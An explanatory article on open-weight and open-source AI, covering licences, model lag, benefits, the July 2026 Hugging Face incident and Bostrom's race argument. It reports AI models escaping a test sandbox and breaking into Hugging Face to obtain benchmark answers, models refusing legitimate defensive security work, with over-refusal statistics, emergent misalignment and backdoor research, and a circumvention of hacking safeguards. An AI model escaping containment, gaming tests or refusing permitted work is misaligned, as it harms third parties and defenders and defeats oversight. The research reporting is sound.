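# Open-source development of powerful AI: benefits and risks of public code and weights, contributor merit systems and community stewardship

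## What is public in an open AI project?

Open-source development of artificial intelligence is the practice of publishing an AI system, or the code behind it, so that other people can download, run, change and share it. The practice takes its name and many of its habits from open-source software, which strangers have written together in public for decades. Unlike ordinary software, an AI system gets most of its behaviour from a long and expensive training process. A developer can publish the result of that training while keeping the process private, and most systems now called "open" are released this way.

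AI developers published models before they began withholding them. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, traces the practice of publishing back to AlexNet, an image-recognition network that anyone could download in 2012, and to OpenAI's first GPT language model in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI held back the successor, GPT-2, for nine months, citing spam and offensive output among its reasons. Commercial motives for secrecy came later. Today 51% of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks are open in some way.

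Most of the powerful AI systems are large language models, which learn to predict text and which developers then train to work through a problem in steps before answering. The wider term "reasoning system" also covers other designs, such as OpenCog Hyperon, a community-built project whose programs draw conclusions by searching and rewriting a large graph of symbols. A person can read much of the important code and stored knowledge in Hyperon, whereas much of what matters in a language model is stored as billions of numbers that a reader can't interpret. Much of the difficulty with the word "open" comes from this difference.

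### The parts of an AI system

Those numbers are the weights. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines without an account, and no owner can switch it off. They can also alter the model. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, from the newsletter AI Central, gives the example of LoRA, which adapts a general model to a specialised task by training a small set of extra numbers. This takes hours on one high-end GPU (the type of chip that does most AI computing). The holder can't tell from the weights where the model's knowledge came from, so they can't audit the sources for bias or copyright problems.

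A model's weights need software to load them and generate answers, and this software is often public even when little else is. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the leading open-weight model, gives instructions for two open-source packages, vLLM and Transformers. Agent software adds another layer. It calls the model repeatedly, passes its output to tools such as a web browser or a command line, and feeds the results back. Outsiders who have the agent software can see which tools the model may use and what checks restrict it, and can substitute a different model. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes a small research agent that Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, released in December 2026 with its weights, code and data.

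Training data is the text, images and other material from which the model learned. Training code filters that material and trains the model on it. An outsider with both and enough computing power can rebuild the model, or rebuild it without a suspect source and compare the results. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users cannot reproduce a model from scratch without them. Data is also useful to people who cannot afford to retrain a model. For example, the release described in Ai2's *Olmo 3* lets users trace the model's behaviour back to its training data.

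Evaluations are the tests that developers run on a model. If the questions and scoring code are public, anyone can check the developer's figures, or run the same tests on a modified version to see what the changes broke. A behaviour specification is a written statement of how the model should act, which developers use in training and testing. It helps outsiders tell whether a behaviour is intended or a fault. For example, if a model refuses a medical question, the weights alone will not show whether its developers wanted it to refuse.

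### Open weights and open source

A developer can publish any of these parts, in full or in part, and hold back the rest, so *AI openness*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, treats openness as a spectrum. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. Calling a model "open-source AI" is a stronger claim of openness. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024.

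Under that definition, everyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. So that people can modify the system in practice, the definition also requires the developer to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This includes where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where others can get any of it that is available publicly or for a fee.

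The list does not include the data itself, and people have argued about this ever since. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* partly fills the gap by requiring developers to share any data that anyone may lawfully copy and pass on, which is a firmer demand than the definition's own wording. Developers need only describe data that is for sale, private material such as medical records, and web pages that others can inspect but may not be allowed to republish.

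Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports critics' view that a model with undisclosed data is not open source at all, because nobody can fully reproduce it or vouch for its security. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* argues that a duty to publish large datasets would handicap open projects against closed rivals that disclose nothing, because such datasets run into privacy law, copyright and other rights that differ by country. A law that lets a developer train on a text often does not let the developer republish it. The Initiative also argues that training data is not the equivalent of a program's source code, since people who modify a trained model don't necessarily go back to the data.

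That is right about adapting a model, but it is a much weaker answer for someone who wants to know whether the model learned from private letters or from documents that an attacker planted, because they can't search for such texts in a description of the dataset, however thorough. In *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), Open Future found the definition most useful for settling what does not count as open-source AI, and considered the data question still open.

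Most developers do not meet even the compromise. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe the definition requires. When the Initiative tested its definition, volunteers judged that OLMo (Ai2's main model family) and Pythia, an older research model, met it, but Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral did not. The Initiative does not treat these results as certification.

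Current releases sit all along the scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is closed, so people can use it only through a service. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) classes Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek as open-weight models. His example of the middle ground is Nemotron, for which NVIDIA releases much but not all of the training data.

Ai2 released Olmicro in full on 30 November 2026. *Introducing Olmicro* lists five small models with their training data, code and evaluation results, plus 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers can use the checkpoints to find when an ability appears, or to resume training partway through with changes. The smallest model takes about a day to pretrain on one machine with eight GPUs, and the largest takes about a week on sixteen such machines, so a well-equipped university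 could repeat the work. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion weights, is about a thousand times the size of the largest Olmicro model.

Apertus, from two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre, is a larger fully open model, with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion weights. On the Swiss AI Initiative's site, *Apertus*, the model's makers promise public documentation of the data, code, methods and "alignment principles". Few lists of open components mention the last of these. Ibrahim (2026) reported in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that people had downloaded the model more than four million times within a year, but that weaknesses on key tasks still kept it from competing with the best models. For now, users can't inspect how the most capable open model was trained.

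### What a licence allows

What people may do with a file published online depends on its licence. Under a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, anyone may use, change and sell the work, provided they keep the copyright and licence notices. The GPL, another common software licence, also requires anyone who distributes a changed version to do so under the same terms. The Open Source Initiative allows that condition for AI as well.

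Other licences restrict use. Meta's terms for Llama ban military and some other uses, and require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. It is doubtful whether such clauses bind anyone in practice, but they do disqualify the model as open-source AI, however much else its maker publishes, because the definition of open-source AI protects use for any purpose.

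According to RedMonk, Alibaba released the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.8-Max under the Apache licence and the 2.4-trillion-weight version under a licence that restricts commercial use. A start-up can build a paid product on the smaller version without asking permission, but needs to check the terms before using the larger one. Software licences rest on copyright, and the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights. For this reason, the Open Source Initiative used the word "terms" instead of "licence" for weights.

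### How a change travels

An invented example illustrates most of the terms open-source developers use for working together. A programmer at a hospital runs an open model with vLLM and finds that vLLM crashes on very long patient records. She copies the project's code to her own account. Her copy is called a fork, and the original project is called upstream. She fixes the bug in her fork and opens a pull request, which is a proposal that upstream adopt her change. A maintainer, who has authority to accept or reject changes, reviews it, may ask for a test showing that the fix works, and then merges or rejects it. If the maintainer merges it, everyone who installs the next version gets the fix. Otherwise, she can keep using her fork, but she will have to adapt her fix to each later upstream version herself.

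Changes to a model's weights are rarely merged back into the original model. Suppose a hospital trains an open-weight model further on its own treatment guidelines. It may be able to publish the resulting derivative model, but the improvement is spread across numbers that no reviewer can read line by line. The company that released the original model will normally train its next version by itself.

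### How far open models trail closed ones

The benefits and risks of open weights depend heavily on how capable the models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how many days open-weight models are behind the frontier. He takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, and counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached that score to the present.

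On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The number grows by one each day until a better open model appears. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days have passed since then. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind (2024), DeepSeek-R1 130 (early 2025) and Kimi K3 95 (July 2026), so the gap does not seem to be closing steadily. The method gives the date when closed models were at the level open ones have reached now, but it doesn't estimate when open models will reach 368. It also leaves out models that companies have built but not released, as Raschka notes, so the lag behind the best private systems is probably longer.

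Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds a similar average lag of four months since January 2026. The lag varies by task. In Mozilla's September comparison, Kimi K3 had taken first place in a ranking for building web pages but clearly trailed Claude Fable 5 on professional knowledge work. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months.

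### To copy, to take part, to decide

"Open" can refer to three rights, and a project may grant one without the others. One is the right to copy, which comes from public files and a licence that lets people use them. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro has this right, within Moonshot's terms.

The right to take part means that outsiders can propose changes and that somebody will consider them. Public AI, a nonprofit that hosts Apertus for the public, publishes the code of its service and invites anyone to send pull requests. This lets outsiders help build the service, but it does not let them take part in training Apertus.

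The right to decide covers what goes into the next version, which values its makers train it towards, who becomes a maintainer and whether there will be a public version at all. Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Meta, after years of publishing Llama, launched its successor Muse Spark as a closed model. People who had built on the earlier releases could keep their copies but had no say in what came next. Forking a project gives a person control of the copy but not the original, and in AI, what they can do with the copy also depends on what they can afford and what the maker has published. A laboratory with eight GPUs can retrain the smallest Olmicro from scratch, on different data if it likes, but it can only adjust the Kimi K3.1 Pro model that Moonshot has already trained.

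## What are the benefits of developing powerful AI in the open?

Supporters claim several benefits for open AI, which depend on different parts of a system being public. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on site needs only the model's weights. A scientist studying why a model behaves as it does may also need the training data. Most powerful open models come with weights and little else, so only some of these benefits are widely available today.

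### Many eyes, and what they can see

The oldest argument for openness comes from software and is often summed up in the programmer Eric Raymond's line "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". If anyone can read a program, people with different knowledge will look at it, and one of them will probably recognise a given fault and can then report it or submit a fix. This works only if people do look. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a public encryption library that much of the web relied on, went unreported for about two years, until 2014.

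The argument fails at its first step for weights, because someone who opens a file of weights sees billions of numbers, and a thousand more readers would see the same. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, objects that people who apply the software argument to weights quietly replace "transparent" with "testable". The objection is sound, because a programmer can find an unsuspected fault by reading code, whereas a test tends to find the kind of fault somebody thought to test for. A model that an attacker has trained to misbehave when it sees a secret phrase can pass every test that leaves the phrase out.

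People who hold the weights can run much better tests than people who can only send questions to a service. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) compares the two. A closed service returns text and sometimes the probability of each answer, but outsiders can't check how the company calculates that probability. With the weights, testers can get the probability of every possible output and the model's internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that they can attack the model with the same tools a real adversary would use.

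Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) depended on this access for *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model further trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, may start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They produced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, by adding only nine very small LoRA adapters. They then recorded the model's internal states during malicious and ordinary answers, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other. The result was a "direction", a pattern of internal activity that goes with malicious behaviour.

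They then trained other versions of the model on different bad data, with larger adapters, and removed the same direction from those versions' internal states. Most of the malicious behaviour disappeared, which suggests that different kinds of bad training data had caused much the same internal change. Six of the nine adapters contributed to malicious behaviour in general, and two contributed only to bad answers on medical questions.

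A closed service was enough to discover the effect. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) had already produced it in GPT-4o for *Emergent Misalignment*, using OpenAI's paid service for further training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this level of access between ordinary use and open weights. But the service doesn't give users access to the model's internal states, so only OpenAI's staff could have found the direction in GPT-4o or removed it. The many-eyes argument therefore supports a narrower claim about open weights, that more laboratories can run experiments inside the model if they have the skill and the GPUs, and that the developer doesn't choose which questions they ask.

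Open weights also help researchers check each other's work. A company can update or retire a hosted model, but a downloaded copy stays the same, so another laboratory can use it years later to repeat an experiment or test the developer's claims about capability and safety. To repeat the training, researchers would also need the training data and code.

To study why a model behaves as it does, researchers often need its training data too. *Instella* (2025), which presents a fully open model with 3 billion weights, gives the examples of how the variety of the training data affects performance on new problems and how early training choices affect reasoning. The paper also reports that earlier fully open models of that size trailed the best open-weight ones by a considerable margin on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The new model was meant to close that gap, but only among small models.

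### Cost and control

The economic argument is that open weights lower prices because customers don't have to buy the model from its developer. Where the licence permits, any company with the hardware can run the model and sell access to it, and competition between these companies pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Customers can then use a cheap model for routine work and pay frontier prices only for hard problems. The launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 supports this argument. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost.

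Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Drew Breunig as saying that Claude Fable was "incredible" but so expensive that people began to think about which model to use for which work. He said Kimi K3 and "even GLM" (from the Chinese company Z.ai) were good enough for most of their code, as were two closed models, Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Some of the saving came from using a weaker model, whether open or closed.

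Someone also has to pay to train open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) lists ways for open-weight companies to earn money, such as hosting models and adapting them for customers, but notes that investors have put far less into these companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic. Low prices last only as long as someone finds it worthwhile to keep publishing these models, and Meta has already launched a closed successor to Llama.

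Open weights also give an organisation control over its data, because it can run the model on its own machines. Its records never reach an AI company, no supplier can change the model, and a cloud outage doesn't stop the work. Brookings adds that a vehicle or a rescue drone may not be able to wait even a few tens of milliseconds for an answer from a distant data centre. But the organisation needs its own hardware and people who can run it securely.

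Closed providers can offer part of this by contract. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes exemptions under which the company retains none of a customer's data, and a planned option for eligible organisations to keep the data in cloud infrastructure they control. That will be enough for many businesses, but they still have to send their data to a model the provider runs, and the provider can change the terms.

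### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 these differences affected Hugging Face, which runs the best-known public site for sharing models and datasets, during an emergency. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced, on a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) later described how the models broke out of their isolated test environment, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and broke into its production systems to get them.

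The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline in which the company counts about 17,600 actions by the attacker. The only customer content the attacker reached was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

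Hugging Face's staff did not know who was behind the attack when they began to investigate. A monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security warnings had flagged the break-in, and the team had to reconstruct the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), they first sent this material to closed models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company later identified the models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable, and wrote that they had refused "a large part of that work".

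So the team switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own machines. They used it to piece together a timeline, list the passwords and access keys the attacker had touched, separate real damage from decoys, and decipher most of the code the attacker had encrypted. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. None of the attack data or the company's credentials left its systems. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had been responsible for the attack.

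The case shows that safeguards on hosted models can block legitimate work at a bad moment, and that an open model was capable enough to do that work. It doesn't show how often this happens, or how much worse the outcome would have been without GLM-5.2, since the time saved is the company's own estimate. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim, because it had AI experts on staff and hardware available, and it has a commercial interest in the lesson. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, "whose business is built around open source AI", told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". Attackers can also download GLM-5.2 and use it without permission. In its own disclosure, the company was more careful than Delangue, and described the episode as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted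 models".

There is broader evidence that AI models refuse defenders' requests. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 requests that students had made to AI models at an American competition where they defended live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3, the open-weight model, 6.6%. The models most often refused requests to secure a system against attack (43.8%), followed by requests to analyse malicious software (34.3%).

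The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to remove this claim, the refusal rate for the first group fell to 13.7%. They suspect that the models had learned to treat such claims as a trick, since attackers make them too.

These figures come from models released in 2024 and count vague answers as refusals, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. The study also found no refusals for log analysis, the task Hugging Face struggled with, presumably because the student logs contained less attack code than Hugging Face's. Llama refused some requests too, but defenders can retrain or replace an open model, while users of a hosted service can only rephrase the request or apply for an exception.

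OpenAI already made such exceptions through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which reduces refusals for security workers whose identity and purpose OpenAI has checked. They can analyse malicious software and take programs apart to see how they work, which covers much of what Hugging Face needed. But OpenAI admitted Hugging Face only after the attack. SANS, a security training organisation, points out that almost all defenders are outside such programmes.

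Anthropic's equivalent, as of October 2026, aims to answer applications within seven business days, which is longer than the whole intrusion lasted. It retains customers' data by default, and Anthropic may later narrow or withdraw access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a review of the incident for security managers, wrote for SANS that the fallback should be a tested model rather than an exception process.

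Vetted access would probably have met the need for analysis if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand. But it would still have meant sending the stolen credentials outside the company, and the investigation would have depended on a supplier, which in OpenAI's case was also the source of the attack. An open model needs preparation too, since a team that has never run one will struggle to set it up during a break-in, and a sensible defender might want to have both options ready.

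### National independence

A month before the attack, users of closed models learned that a government can cut off their access. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to stop Anthropic from distributing two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because someone had reportedly got around Fable's safeguards on hacking. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a protest. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, one critic warned that blunt restrictions could split security teams that rely on staff from abroad.

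Open weights can also make a country less dependent on foreign suppliers. If a country's hospitals, banks and ministries use AI through a foreign company, that company or its home government can withdraw the service, but nobody abroad can switch off weights the country already holds. A government can still forbid its own companies to use them. Sherman (2026) observes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that if Washington had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American models that had refused to help.

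Sherman also accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, which are hidden flaws planted to be exploited later. Running a model on a disconnected machine limits what a backdoor can do but doesn't remove it. Open weights make a sudden cut-off much less damaging, because a country that has downloaded a foreign model can keep using and adapting that version. But it still relies on the foreign developer for the next version unless it can afford to train its own.

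When American supporters of openness talk about national interest, they often mean influence over other countries. Brookings wants the United States to produce open models that the rest of the world will adopt, and warns that rules against them would let other countries take the lead. This aim is in tension with the promise that open models will free countries from foreign suppliers.

### Power in a few companies

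Training a frontier model costs so much that only a few companies can do it. If everyone else can reach the best AI only through those companies, a small number of executives decide what it costs, what people may use it for and which values it reflects. The companies can also spend their wealth on shaping the law. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of "regulatory capture", in which safety rules could protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Published weights reduce these companies' power because customers can switch to an open model, so the companies have to be more careful about what they charge and what they refuse.

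How much protection this gives depends on how good the alternative is. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best public closed model, which makes it a real alternative for most work. It is a poorer one for anyone who needs the best system, and it doesn't help against a company that keeps its strongest model for itself. A model of that size also needs a lot of expensive hardware, so some of the power that leaves the AI companies goes to those that sell chips and cloud computing. Whoever trains the model also still decides what goes into the next version.

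States can concentrate power too. In Anthropic's statement of 27 July 2026 on open-weight models, chief executive Dario Amodei says his main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. He considers it irrelevant whether such a government publishes its models, because the most dangerous one may be a secret system for its army. Open weights would do little to help the victims of a state with a much stronger private model, but they are better at limiting what a dominant supplier can charge or forbid.

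### The letter of 24 July 2026

Most of these arguments appear in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that Microsoft organised eight days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. American officials were then considering how to respond to Chinese open-weight models, and some accused Chinese companies of copying American ones. The signatories do not mention China. They ask the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and want targeted legal remedies against companies that use it unlawfully.

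*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) concedes "real and distinct risks". Developers lose control of weights once they release them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models are dangerous too, because they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect and reliance on the same few models exposes all their users together. Their argument that openness improves safety relies on a comparison with open-source software, and they don't discuss biological weapons, where a defender may have no quick equivalent of a software patch.

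The letter began with 25 signatories. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent, though Google and OpenAI added their names over the following weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Huxiu noticed some double counting in the original list, where the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group, signed alongside the two investors that had founded it, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator.

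Many of the signatories would profit from what they recommend. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run models. Cloud companies can rent out the machines, start-ups can build their products on cheaper models, and investors own shares in those start-ups. It is less clear how OpenAI and Google would benefit, since both mainly sell closed models, but the letter commits nobody to publishing anything, so they gave up little by signing it.

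Anthropic, the most prominent company not to sign, has a commercial interest in opposing open models, because cheap ones compete with its own. In his statement, Amodei denies ever wanting a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, "at least for some use cases". He rejects their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he expects attackers to benefit more, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years to manufacture and distribute. To settle the disagreement, he wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

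## What does publishing code and methods change, apart from the weights?

Microsoft's letter and Amodei's reply are mainly about weights, but developers also publish code and papers explaining their methods. These don't amount to a working model, so what people gain from them depends much more on the data, computing power or models they already have.

### Who gains from each kind of code

A training framework is software that spreads model training across many chips. Anyone can use a public one, on a single GPU for small experiments or on thousands for a frontier model. A public framework speeds up followers more than leaders, because a large company could afford to write its own. Large companies still publish frameworks, partly because students and future employees then learn to use them.

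Small experiments have become very cheap. The full run behind *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cost $5.44 on one rented GPU. The researchers archived their code, settings and random seeds but discarded the trained weights, since anyone can recreate them in about five and a half GPU-hours. At this scale, publishing the method is almost as good as publishing the model. But the experiment started from someone else's published model, and very few organisations could afford to rebuild a frontier model from its code.

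A reinforcement-learning environment is a simulated workspace where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. It might contain a broken program and tests that pass once the model has repaired it. Training then makes successful behaviour more likely. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, mainly by training it in a larger and more varied set of environments. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, this raised its score on a general index of AI ability from 53 to 60, level with Kimi K3. Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build some. Public environments would save a developer trying to catch up much of this work, provided it has a good base model and enough chips to run the attempts. Leading developers can download them too, and can run more attempts at each task.

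Agent software has the most potential users, because they need only access to a model and don't have to train one. It can also make up for a weaker model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that the security firm Aisle claims its agents beat Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in several tests. Anthropic shares its software for finding flaws only with security teams that qualify, but Cisco has published a specification that helps anyone build a similar system.

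A published recipe, or description of the training steps, is the easiest of these to copy and the hardest to take back. Readers need the skill to fill in what the paper leaves out, and AI may soon supply some of that skill. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes agents trained to repeat published experiments on a smaller scale. An agent receives a paper with one figure removed and tries to reproduce the result. An AI judge then compares the agent's plot with the original and assesses the quality of the experiment. If such agents become reliable, keeping the code private will do much less to protect a published method, and computing power will matter even more.

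### How the DeepSeek-R1 recipe spread

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its model R1 and a paper on how it trained the model. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, whose training method OpenAI had kept private.

The central idea was to train the model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at a problem, the program gives each a reward, and an algorithm called GRPO, which DeepSeek had published in 2024, compares each attempt with the group:

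advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts at a problem are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers have to choose problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Earlier methods used a second neural network to estimate how well an attempt should do. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and makes the method more affordable for small teams.

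DeepSeek did not publish its training data or many of its settings, so other teams had to work them out (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes several attempts under way by April. Hugging Face's Open-R1 aimed to reproduce the whole process in public. SimpleRL-Reason, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested the method on small models, and TinyZero, from Berkeley, tried to do it as cheaply as possible. By May, Zhang and colleagues could compare eight training datasets from other teams, ranging from 817 examples to 1.4 million.

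These teams' replications matched a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's answers, not R1 itself. That model has 32 billion weights and scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest for school students. A project called Light-R1 reached 73.0% with a model of the same size, and another, AM, reached 72.7%. The teams had started from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models and trained them on worked solutions written by R1, so they depended on two published models as well as a published method.

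Teams that used reinforcement learning without R1's answers did less well at first. For models of about 7 billion weights, their best result listed in the April paper is 43.3% on the same contest, while DeepSeek's model of that size, which had learned from R1's answers, scored 55.5%. The comparison is rough because the training data differed. Some of the scores may also be too high, since only two of the surveyed projects reported properly checking their data for test questions. Still, R1's answers seem to have helped small teams more than its recipe did in those first months. The recipe has lasted longer, and researchers can now run small experiments of this kind for a few dollars.

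### Bostrom's argument about a race

The spread of R1 is the kind of event that worried the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He uses "openness" mostly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas. He doesn't list trained weights separately, so his analysis applies more directly to code and methods than to the weights people argue about today.

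Bostrom expects openness to do good in the short run. Any number of people can use the same code or idea at little extra cost, so useful techniques spread faster. Over a longer period, companies might invest less in research if competitors can copy the results. But researchers would duplicate less work, and a company could still profit by selling consulting or hardware that makes the idea useful. He thinks one laboratory choosing to be more open would probably speed up progress, but he can't say whether a rule forcing openness on everyone would.

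His long-run argument is about AI that equals or exceeds human ability in general. If every developer has the same algorithms, the main remaining differences are computing power and data, so more developers will be close to the front and the leader will have a smaller margin. Suppose the leader has such a system almost ready but needs six more months to design and test a way of controlling it. If a rival is three months behind, the leader can't finish this work without losing its lead. With more rivals, it is also more likely that at least one will go ahead without the safeguards. The same pressure applies to any safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable.

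Bostrom also sees advantages in the long run. Openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI to itself. Outsiders may notice dangers that developers miss, because it is easier to fool oneself about a system's safety than about its abilities, which get tested all the time. But he judges the loss of the leader's margin to be an important cost, and his verdict depends on what developers share:

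- Sharing safety methods is good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else.
- Openness about goals and governance is generally welcome, because rivals who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to rush.
- Openness about capabilities helps society prepare, but could also intensify the race.
- Sharing science and code costs little while advanced AI is far off, because the information would have spread by then anyway, and costs more near the end.

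He does not assess data separately, but his argument implies that sharing it would remove one of the two remaining differences between developers.

A developer could therefore start open and close later, as OpenAI did. Bostrom points out that if a developer can withdraw openness, people can't rely on it as a promise to share advanced AI. In *Clopen AI*, an early response to a draft of Bostrom's paper, Krakovna (2016) also considers the aspects of openness separately, and says the fear of a few people controlling advanced AI and its values is justified.

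### Which premises still hold

Bostrom's premise about computing power has held up well. The teams that copied R1's method could match the small models derived from R1, but they lacked the chips to train another R1. Computing power is also a common reason to expect American companies to stay ahead, and Axios quotes one executive making this argument about both chips and data.

It is less clear that openness makes the race close. On the index that put GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 at 60 in August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 61 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63. The three American companies keep most of their current training methods private, yet their models scored within two points of each other. Ideas also spread when employees change jobs, as Bostrom noted, and different teams can find the same solution independently. If open developers stopped publishing, the leader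 would still have close rivals, but fewer of them, which matters for Bostrom's point about the least careful one.

His description of the leading laboratories as largely open no longer applies. They now publish so little that knowledge flows mostly from followers to leaders. Anthropic, for example, can read DeepSeek's papers without revealing its own latest methods. Methods published by a follower mainly help other followers catch up, and when they contain a new idea, the leaders can use it too, with more chips. This weakens the case against publishing methods from behind the frontier, but it doesn't give leaders a reason to publish theirs.

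The margin is small. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of about three months is half the time Bostrom's imaginary leader needs for its safety work. In hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. We can't tell from these figures how much of the catching up is due to public code, because the developers also had access to other companies' weights and outputs.

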